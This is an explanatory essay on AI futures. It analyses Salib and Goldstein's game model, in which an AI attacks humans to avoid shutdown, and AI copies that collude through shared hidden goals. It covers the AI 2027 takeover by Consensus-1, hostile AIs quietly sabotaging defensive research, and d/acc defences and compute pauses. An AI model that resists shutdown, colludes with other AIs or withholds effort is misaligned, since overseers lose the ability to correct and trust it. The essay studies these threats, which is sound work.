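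Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goal will want to shut it down or retrain it, because work towards that goal wastes the company's computing power. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either ignore the other or attack it, which means permanently disempowering it. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

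| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Whatever the humans do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they ignore it, and 1,000 instead of nothing if they attack. The same is true for the humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

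A right not to be deleted would be an unreliable solution. Suppose the law forbids humans to delete the AI but still lets them make it work for them, which gives the AI 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, which would get it only 1,000. But this result depends on the exact numbers. If attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000, and there isn't enough for both. The humans would also have a reason to take the right away later, since they lose whatever the AI gains from it.

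Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power that it can use as it likes. Courts can easily enforce a sale of computing power, but a contract never to attack would be worthless because the courts might not survive an attack. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking a peaceful opponent.

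This sum counts later gains as equal to gains today. If later gains are discounted steeply enough, no number of exchanges makes trade better than attack, though Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would, in general, just mean that more exchanges were necessary. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. Trade beats attack in this model only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but an AI that is impatient, or expects humans to cancel its rights soon, might still attack.

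Peace also depends on what each side expects the other to do. Even when trade is worth more than any attack, a side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs could also help with this, because granting them would signal that humans intend to trade.

The humans also need something to sell, which will be their labour once the AIs have bought the resources they want. Even if AIs eventually become better than people at everything, they could still gain by hiring people. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its servers, which leaves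 it more computing power for finding primes.

This only works if the AI is short of something that people don't need. An AI that is short of computer chips can gain by hiring people, who can live without chips. But an AI that is short of energy would use less of it by doing the work itself, and would have a reason to take over the power supply and let humans starve. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and also accept that rights wouldn't restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses.

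Research on human conflicts gives the argument some support. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have a history of trading with each other. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But no side in these conflicts could copy itself or become far more capable within a year. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve or reproduce themselves, partly because such changes could upset the payoffs.

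If the plan works, humans keep their lives and property and may become very rich, but they share the world with AIs that need not care about them. In the Sovereign Contender scenario, the AIs would rule separate territories. The commenter who suggested it to Dai called it a "semi-success", because some of these AIs might come close to the best possible aligned AI while others might be completely inhuman.

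Such rulers could keep the peace because war would destroy resources they want. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, two sides would destroy 20% of all resources by fighting, and each has an even chance of winning. Each can therefore expect 40% from a war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. But the calculation leaves out the humans in each territory, whose lives depend on which AI rules them. Peace would protect people under a good ruler, but it would also stop anyone from rescuing people under a bad one.

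### Could one party outgrow the rest?

A balance that works between equals may fail once one of them pulls ahead, and fast growth makes that much more likely. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. The American economy then multiplies by 2.5 every year and China's by 2, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.25 a year. If the two started equal, the American economy would be about 9.3 times as large after ten years, even though China's would have grown more than a thousandfold. With growth rates of 3% and 2%, the lead after ten years would be only about 10%, and a lead of 9.3 times would take nearly 230 years.

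Here one country simply grows faster than the other. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a case in which both follow the same rule but growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because AI lets countries turn output into more labour. Output at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1. By the time the larger has grown to 20, the smaller has reached only about 1.8, so a twofold lead has become an elevenfold one.

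Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade with one another grow together. A country with a quarter of world output couldn't outgrow the rest if they formed a bloc. It would first need more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The spread of technology is a greater obstacle. Lagging countries can copy what the leader had to invent, and American AIs might earn the most by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave much of the new industry in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

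In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma simulated two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, copying and slow investment let the follower catch up. In others, a modest lead became extreme dominance, because using AI widely produced data and income that paid for better AI and more hardware. This could happen even if AI never improved itself. The follower was much more likely to prevent it while the gap was still small. The model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so it applies to states and perhaps owners, but not to AIs that have escaped human control.

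Private owners could face the same problem. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control 1% of the world's output. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. But its members might share an ideology that kept them together, or use AI to make a binding promise not to split again.

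In Plan A, the United States, China and other countries deal with unequal growth by limiting AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor. That might keep the powers roughly equal, but they would then depend on an agreement to preserve a balance that was supposed to last without one.

### When the AIs work together

The parties might also collude instead of checking one another. Drexler hoped that diversity among AI services would prevent this, and the same hope applies to AIs that serve different owners.

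Suppose ten owners each control a tenth of the world's computing power, and six of them use copies of the same model. If those copies share a hidden goal, together they could direct 60% of the computing power. There would then be one large actor and four small ones, even though the owners believe they have ten competing AIs. Salib and Goldstein's game-theoretic model similarly treats all AIs as a single player. They argue that this may be accurate, because copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as one decision-maker. They also warn that if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, legal rights might no longer give them a reason to remain peaceful.

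AIs with different goals would find it harder to conspire, since they would have to agree on how to share the gains and trust one another to keep to the agreement. CICERO, a Meta system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, suggests that such trust could be scarce. Salib and Goldstein report that it plays better than the average person partly because it persuades people to form alliances with it and then breaks them. Such betrayal would hinder a conspiracy against humans, but also an alliance against an AI trying to take over. The evidence is limited because CICERO was dealing with people rather than other AIs, in a game that often rewards betrayal.

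Owners could make collusion harder by using models from different developers and recording what their AIs tell one another. But most owners will want whichever model is best, which gives them a commercial incentive to choose the same one. An AI with property rights might also expose a plot in return for payment, but it could expect to gain more by joining if the plot seemed likely to succeed.

### A balance can hold while humans lose

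Humans could also lose control even if no party attacked another. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described such a case in a 2021 essay on multipolar failure. In his scenario, companies automate their work and then their management, because automated companies are faster and cheaper. They trade more and more with one another, and people gradually become unable to follow what the companies are doing. The companies then use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people are certain that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. No AI seizes power, and no single company could prevent the disaster by holding back, because a competitor would take its place.

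Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose much of their influence. For example, a government that gets its revenue from automated companies and keeps order with automated police has little reason to fear a strike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen gradually, without a sudden leap in what AI can do or an openly hostile AI.

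The competition that prevents any one party from taking over can also push all of them to hand their decisions to machines sooner. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and an owner who often overrules an AI may lose money to one who lets the AI decide.

AIs that are aligned with their owners might warn them. An owner could ask where the economy was heading and get an honest answer, which nobody in Critch's story seems to have. But an owner who learned that farmland was disappearing would still lose business by acting alone, so the owners would need to agree on limits and enforce them.

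Another reply is that people may keep some bargaining power because their work stays valuable. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that human work could remain valuable long after AIs surpass people at every task. But they accept that their argument fails if AIs are short of something people also need. Critch's story is close to that case, because its companies consume land and water that people need to live.

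People could also live on a share of what the machines produce. In Plan A, they receive a citizen's dividend, tied to computing power, that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This would replace their wages but not the influence they had when their work was needed, because they could no longer strike. They would have to rely on their votes, and on a government that still had to respect those votes.

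*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will be uninterrupted. That assumption could be wrong, because mass unemployment or a series of accidents might lead people to impose bans, go on strike or pass new laws while they still had the power to do so. They would have to react early, though. In Critch's story, people do eventually object, but by then the companies supply most of what they need to live.

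## Could defensive technology outpace attack?

A vaccine protects people from a released virus even if nobody learns who released it, while a threat of retaliation only works on attackers who fear the response. Supporters of defensive technology want many more protections like vaccines in place before AI makes attacks easy. People might then survive an attack by a hostile AI, a reckless government or a terrorist group without having to control all of them in advance.

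The offence–defence balance describes how hard it is to attack compared with defending, given the technology of the day. Cannon shifted it towards attackers by breaking castle walls. Clean water shifted it towards defence against cholera, protecting even people who had never heard of the disease.

### Changing the order of inventions

The idea goes back at least to 2002, when Bostrom called it differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. He thought a ban on a commercially valuable technology would almost never hold completely, and that a single breach could be fatal with something like a self-replicating nanorobot. But governments and funders can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He wanted them to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones, so that vaccines, sensors and protective gear would arrive before new biological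 weapons.

Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to develop early because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous gap between the first destructive nanorobots and the defences against them. The principle of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones can therefore support racing towards AI or holding it back, depending on whether one fears AI more than the dangers it might remove.

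*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the principle into advice for research funders and regulators. It distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, as carbon capture changes a coal plant. A defensive technology protects people from the risky technology without changing it. A substitute, such as solar panels, provides similar benefits with less risk. In AI, alignment research would count as safety technology, and Drexler's bounded services might be a substitute for agents. Defensive technology is attractive because it could still work if alignment failed.

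In a later book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, their co-author Anders Sandberg reviewed past bans and found that none was completely effective. Bans tend to hold when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes the decisions. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, as with file sharing.

The risk grows with the number of actors. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to build something dangerous, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Sandberg points out that the same logic helps defence. If ten funders each have only a 10% chance of backing a useful protection, there is also about a 65% chance that at least one will. This is a good argument about invention, but it doesn't apply to deployment, because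 one funder can pay for a better air filter but millions of landlords have to decide to install it.

Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. Engineers can foresee that powerful quantum computers would break most of the encryption now in use, so they can design and install replacements first. Sandberg thinks this approach works best when, as here, the threat is specific and the protection acts on it directly. General-purpose technologies are much harder to sort into good and bad. For example, an AI that finds software flaws can help the software's owner defend it or help a thief attack it.

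### Buterin's four kinds of defence

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, turned the principle into a political programme. He was responding to technologists who wanted to speed up everything, but he was also uneasy about people who wanted to slow progress down. He called his position d/acc, for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential.

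Buterin divides defence into four domains. Physical defence includes missile shields, but he thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Biological defence includes air filters, rapid tests, vaccines and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs. Cyber defence protects computers and the money and data on them. Information defence counters scams, false claims and manipulation with tools such as Community Notes, which adds context to misleading social media posts.

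Cyber defence differs from information defence in that people can more easily agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who empties a stranger's bank account is a thief, but they may disagree about whether a political post is misleading. Somebody then has to decide, and whoever decides gains power over everyone else.

This worry about power explains why Buterin ties defence to decentralisation. Small communities can govern themselves when defence is easy. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive among stronger neighbours with power spread across its cantons. If defence is hard, people need a strong protector, who may then stay in charge for good. Better defences also give governments fewer reasons to use force on their own citizens. A quick vaccine, for example, removes the need to punish people for spreading a disease. Central authorities also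 make mistakes, and Buterin faults the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

The link is plausible, but Switzerland is weak evidence for a general rule, since mountains have also sheltered warlords. Good defences can protect a democracy from invaders, but they can also protect a dictator from people trying to free his subjects. That may be why Buterin treats decentralisation as a separate requirement instead of assuming it will follow from defence.

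### A pandemic in 2042

The follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), describes how the biological part might work in a scenario set in 2042. A new virus may be spreading in your city. Monitoring of waste water and social media caught the last two potential pandemics early enough to stop them completely. This time, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases.

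Scientists identified the virus's genetic sequence yesterday, and a software update already lets pocket air testers recognise it from a single breath or 15 minutes of indoor air. Within weeks, any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from free instructions. Most people do nothing yet, because the buildings they use already filter the air. Someone with a weak immune system has an AI assistant that picks restaurants with the cleanest air. The assistant uses data from thousands of other people's devices, and cryptography hides whose data it is.

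Two months later the outbreak is over. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeped and stayed home if infected, which was enough because filtered air had already slowed the virus.

A calculation shows why Buterin wants several layers. Suppose each infected person would normally infect six others, and clean air cuts this to 1.5. If 60% of people then follow the advice and infect nobody, the average number of new infections per case falls to 0.6, and 1,000 cases shrink to about six after ten rounds of infection. Without clean air, the average would be 2.4, and 1,000 cases would grow to more than six million. Clean air alone would also fail, since cases keep growing when the average is above one.

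This example leaves out an intelligent attacker, who might release several viruses at once or tamper with the update so that the testers never beep. It also takes for granted three conditions that d/acc must meet to lead to a good outcome with AI. Defence must be able to win in every domain where a defeat would be fatal, people must install it in time, and the AIs that design and run it must be trustworthy.

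### Does defence have to win everywhere?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours about his 2023 essay, Buterin said that an advantage for attackers in one domain need not be a disaster, because strong defence in other domains can compensate. He thought this had happened many times in the history of war.

Whether defensive technology can outpace attack depends on how the attack works, because strong defences in one domain can make up for weak defences in another only when the attack has to get through both. For example, if an AI has to hack a laboratory to make a virus, the laboratory's computer security protects people who have no defence against the virus itself. It doesn't protect them from an attacker who already has a laboratory.

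Dai replied to Buterin in 2023 that the programme was close to Dai's own thinking, but that AI might work against each part of it. AI may favour attack in at least one area, the manipulation of people. Manipulating someone is a fairly simple optimization problem, because the attacker can try different messages and measure which ones succeed. Someone selling a fake cure, for instance, can count sales. Teaching an AI to defend people from manipulation is much harder, because it has to identify which arguments ought to persuade them. An AI that blocked everything that changes its user's mind would also block true arguments.

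Dai also worried about decentralisation and democracy. A company run by many copies of one AI would have far fewer coordination problems than one run by people, so it could profitably take over a much larger part of the economy. Finally, AI might speed up science and engineering more than philosophy, because developers can train it on questions whose answers they can check, and philosophy has few of those. People could then acquire new powers faster than they work out how to use them.

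Buterin later proposed giving each person a loyal AI that runs on their own device. Someone facing a brilliant AI persuader would then have an adviser almost as capable. This would help against scams, because the adviser could check a web address or look up a company. It doesn't answer Dai's point about moral and political arguments, because even a more intelligent adviser would need some standard for telling good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

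### Would people install it in time?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI's most important effect on hacking up to 2027 would probably come from its use in finding and exploiting software flaws. It also expected AI to help attackers exploit publicly known flaws in systems that organisations had not yet updated.

Attacks were already increasing. CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* reports that the agency counted 204 nationally significant attacks in one year, up from 89 the year before. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), the agency managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed states were behind about three-quarters of them. The two totals count different things, so they don't show whether attacks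 levelled off, and neither isolates AI's role.

In autumn 2026 the agency reported a further rise in attacks, but found that good security practice stops nearly all of them. This supports Buterin's view that defence can win in cyberspace. The evidence on deployment is less encouraging, because many organisations still hadn't adopted good practice despite having known about it for years.

AI can also find flaws faster than people can fix them. Suppose a hospital can safely test and install 30 software updates a month, and AI tools lead suppliers to issue 50. After a year the hospital is 240 updates behind, and attackers can study each missing update to find the flaw it fixes. If the hospital skips testing to catch up, a faulty update may shut it down. Organisations felt this strain in 2026 as they hurried to patch flaws AI had found. Buterin expects that developers will eventually find nearly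 all dangerous bugs before they release a program. That would spare hospitals much of this work, but only once they have replaced their old software.

Biology has a similar gap between having a defence and using it everywhere. Buterin noted in 2023 that a person can design a genetic sequence, send it to a company that makes DNA, and receive the DNA within five days. Companies can screen orders against lists of dangerous pathogens. Sandberg proposes better screening as a case for differential development, because a list won't catch harmful sequences that aren't on it. He adds that benchtop machines that make DNA will also need new safeguards.

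Screening protects people only if nearly every supplier does it, since an attacker needs just one that doesn't. An air filter, by contrast, helps the people in one building even if no other building has one. Screening may well be cheaper than refitting the world's buildings, but it depends on enforcing rules on every supplier, which makes it harder to reconcile with Buterin's wish to avoid central control.

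The remaining obstacle is money. Many defences benefit everyone a little and earn their makers nothing, especially when the makers publish the designs for free, as Buterin prefers. He wants new ways to fund such work, including a system in which human jurors compare small sets of projects and AI models extend their judgements to the rest. Solar power shows that patient funding can succeed. According to Sandberg, the price of a panel falls by about 20% each time total shipments double, so ten doublings bring it down to about 11% of its original price. If air sensors or ultraviolet lamps followed the same curve, early buyers would make them affordable for everyone else. But total shipments would have to grow about a thousandfold to double ten times, and dangerous AI may arrive before then.

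Another answer is to choose defences that pay for themselves. In the d/acc scenario that the Foresight Institute published alongside its Tool AI scenario, communities own solar panels and batteries that earn money by trading electricity with the grid. In a blackout, they can disconnect and power themselves. Similarly, local farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture. A commenter liked the idea of earning money from the grid but objected that batteries were still far too expensive to store several days' power, and that growing food under artificial light wastes energy. In the scenario, rich communities get reliable backup systems while poorer ones stay vulnerable. That would be a serious weakness in a pandemic, because an outbreak in an unprotected city gives the virus more chances to spread to all the others.

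### If there are only a few years

The critics who most impressed Buterin accepted that this might work over half a century. But they thought AGI could be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. If so, speeding up good technology would take too long, and somebody would also have to slow down harmful technology. In the 2025 essay, Buterin admitted that he had offered no specific plan for this, and he set out what he would support if AI proved very dangerous and arrived within about five years.

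He would start with liability, making people who use, build or supply AI pay for the harm it causes. He prefers to hold users responsible where possible, because they decide what to do with the system and would demand safer products from developers. But a user may have no money, so he would include the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable as well. If an AI took over a badly protected DNA machine and made a virus with it, the machine's owner would have to pay. Every laboratory would then have a reason to protect its equipment, whatever the AI companies did.

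Liability has limits. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and they are hard to sue. Courts also act after the damage is done, and they may not survive a large enough catastrophe.

If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a secure chip that keeps each machine running only if it receives a digital signature from each of three international bodies every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies couldn't shut down one country's data centres while keeping another's running. Consumer devices would be exempt.

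Because the machines need all three signatures, any one body could stop them by refusing to sign. This makes it hard for a government to block a pause, but a government that gained control of one body could stop the world's AI for its own reasons. A shutdown would also hurt defenders, since researchers using AI to design a vaccine would lose most of their computing power in the same week as the laboratory that had caused the alarm. Buterin accepts this for the sake of equal treatment, because he expects any scheme with exceptions to end up exempting the military.

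He calls both ideas "temporary stopgaps". He argues that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, and that no signature scheme could stop it then. The pause is useful only if people use it to build lasting defences. Relying on a pause is also a large concession for someone who distrusts central control, because in an emergency his decentralised programme would depend on three institutions that the whole world has to obey.

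### Who would build the defences?

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In one ending, American developers race against China and wrongly believe they have made their AI safe. A system called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

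In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though people cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

He estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together that is a factor of 18, which he thought would stop even measles. A common estimate is that one person with measles infects around 15 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would bring this to 0.8, just below the 1 needed for measles to keep spreading. His more cautious estimate of a tenfold cut would leave it at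 1.5, so measles would still spread, and an engineered virus could be worse.

Buterin thought that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking at all, though he didn't claim that humans would win such a war easily. He named three preconditions: local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

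Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with much of this. He accepted that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, and that longer timelines would allow more of it. He disagreed with Buterin's advice to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves. He pointed out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. For superintelligence, he thought the best strategy was to make sure the most powerful AIs were trustworthy.

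Kokotajlo's main objection was that nobody would be left to build the defences. In the scenario, humans never learn to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal personal adviser. A rival company with a friendly AI could help, but the leaders might have bought it or driven it out of business. Even a rival only six months behind might lose. He would have been more hopeful with several companies within three months of one another, but he expected making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by longer than that.

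Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI might take over, thought six months mattered less. An AI attempting a takeover has to build physical infrastructure too, and if this takes years, a defender that starts six months later can still be in time. Both views depend on how fast AI could transform industry, because a six-month delay is fatal if factories double in a month but minor if they double in five years.

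In the same discussion, Abram Demski, another AI researcher, argued that if the best AIs are all hostile and working together, the best defensive tools will come from them. They could avoid inventing whatever would stop them, or supply versions that don't work. Davidson replied that people might notice. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a good idea that the AI had missed, the company would have evidence that the AI was holding back and could train it to stop.

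Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on such evidence. A hostile AI could visibly work on many defences and neglect only the ones that mattered, and employees would argue about whether this was sabotage or an honest difference in priorities. He compared this to OpenAI, which could do much more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power but faces no great outcry for not doing so. Lukas Finnveden answered that a company's whole staff has far more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if the whole staff distrusted the AI. He had imagined that the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees were suspicious.

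Davidson's test can reveal a missing idea only if human experts already have it, and it is much worse at finding a hidden flaw in a tool that seems to work. This weakness matters less for simple defences. People can design an air filter themselves and test it by releasing harmless particles in a room and measuring how many remain. They can also install it before any superintelligence exists to interfere. At the other extreme, Buterin suggests that by 2030 the world of *AI 2027* should have wearable devices that print medicines and inject them on the spot. Whoever controlled the software in such a device could easily use it as a weapon.

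Kokotajlo's objection therefore applies much less to simple defences that people install early than to defences that only a superintelligence can design. Early defences could protect people from terrorists and weaker AIs, and might delay a stronger AI. Against a superintelligence that keeps inventing new attacks, people would still need a trustworthy AI of roughly equal ability.

Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic when one party gets very far ahead, which is why he wants AI capabilities to spread. Against superintelligence, d/acc therefore needs a balance among several AIs as well as good defences. In 2023 Buterin doubted that such a balance would last, having seen how much effort it took to keep power spread out on Ethereum. The share of the network that relied on its most popular software fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked together to reduce it.

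## Could AI tools for reasoning and negotiation secure a good outcome?

Ethereum's users spread power out again because they noticed that too many of them relied on one program, and enough of them agreed to switch. Governments and AI companies may also need to notice a danger and agree on what to do about it, but with more at stake and less trust. Some researchers want AI tools to help by forecasting risks, checking facts, finding compromises between opponents, and verifying that each side keeps its promises.

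In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people worried about catastrophe should speed up the development of such tools instead of waiting for the market to produce them. Epistemic tools help people work out what is true and what is likely to happen, while coordination tools help them reach and keep agreements. The paper also includes tools for particular risks, such as AI that automates alignment research or detects new viruses, but these fit fairly well under Dai's Research Assistant or Buterin's defences.

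### From a better forecast to an averted disaster

Suppose two rival governments are each about to let AI systems design their own successors. Each government's forecasting tool estimates a 25% chance of losing control, while ministers had assumed 2%. Journalists and opposition parties check the estimate with their own tools and get similar answers, so both leaders come under pressure to slow down. A negotiating tool then finds a limit that both can accept, AI inspectors confirm that both are keeping to it, and nobody builds the dangerous system.

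This story depends on leaders avoiding a disaster once they see it coming. Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that they often would. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because the vast majority of powerful people don't want a takeover but many underestimate the chance of one. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, his estimate of it would more than halve. This is a personal judgement, and it assumes people already have accurate beliefs, so it leaves out the chance that good tools fail to change anyone's mind.

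Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so a deliberate effort might speed them up by only a few months, or by a year or more if they aren't very profitable. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that could be enough while AI is improving quickly. If a dangerous capability would arrive in month 24 and the tool that warns of it in month 27, speeding up the tool by four months would make it available a month before the capability. People could collect training data, design tests for developers to compete on, persuade AI companies to set aside computing power, or prepare institutions to use the tools. None of this needs everyone's consent, whereas delaying a harmful technology often does. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this now.

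One worry is that speeding up any use of AI speeds up AI as a whole. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) answers that some tools, such as those for negotiation, seem peripheral to AI progress. This answer is weaker for forecasting tools, because most of them are frontier models with extra software, and demand for them helps pay for better models.

### Can AI predict what leaders need to know?

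The extra software leads the model through a long research process. Scott Alexander tried such a system for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asking how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. Three minutes later it put the chance for the United States at 7%, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and few people would use a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, would have needed weeks and charged thousands of dollars.

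*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI now does about as well as superforecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a separate comparison, described in its *FutureEval* (2026). Developers enter bots in a tournament every four months, and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. In spring 2025, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question. By November 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters equalled or beat top human performance in the Metaculus Cup, another of the site's contests.

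Most of these questions are about whether something will happen. A government considering a treaty needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if it signs. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse. Experts told Alexander they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top human forecasters on such questions.

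Even an accurate conditional forecast can give the wrong advice. Suppose a treaty halves the chance of a serious AI accident, from 4% to 2% in calm years and from 40% to 20% in dangerous ones. Half of all years are dangerous, and governments sign treaties in 90% of dangerous years but only 10% of calm ones. The chance of an accident in a year with a treaty is then

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%,

and in a year without one it is

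0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%.

A forecaster who correctly reported these figures would make the treaty look harmful, although it halves the danger in every year.

To find the treaty's effect, a forecaster has to compare years that differ only in whether there is a treaty. AI could attempt this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which are far too many for a human team to forecast but would only somewhat increase the cost of using AI. Checking the results is difficult because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

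Forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous problems in mathematics, that year, and AI then solved one. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which may work badly for a technology that keeps doing things for the first time. Some experts reply that these errors were one big mistake about the speed of AI, repeated across many related questions. Alexander asked whether telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress would help. The experts said the forecaster would just raise all its estimates without working out what fast progress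 would lead to.

The most important question for this route is whether a treaty signed now would prevent an AI catastrophe by 2045. AI's success at forecasting elections and car sales is weak evidence that it can answer this question, which is conditional, causal, long-range and about AI. Short-range warnings are more promising because an AI that forecasts next month's cyberattacks can build up a record that officials can check.

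### Helping people agree on a statement or a fact

People who accept the same forecast may still want different policies. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in the United Kingdom discussed divisive political questions, and each member privately wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements for the group, another model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used a voting rule to pick one based on those predictions. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

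More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The AI was only slightly better than the mediators, but one system could serve thousands of groups at once. Participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas a government that accepts a limit on AI may give up a military advantage. The AI also didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false.

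Community Notes, which Buterin gives as an example of information defence, deals with facts. Users of the social network X write short corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate them. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide what counts as misleading, so the system predicts each rating as

rating = *μ* + *u* + *n* + (*f* × *g*),

where *μ* is the average, *u* is how generous the rater is, *n* is how helpful the note is, and *f* and *g* are the political leanings of the rater and the note. A note appears only if *n* is high enough. If a thousand people on the left praise a note and everyone on the right rejects it, the political term accounts for the praise and *n* stays low. Notes that win approval from both camps get a high *n*.

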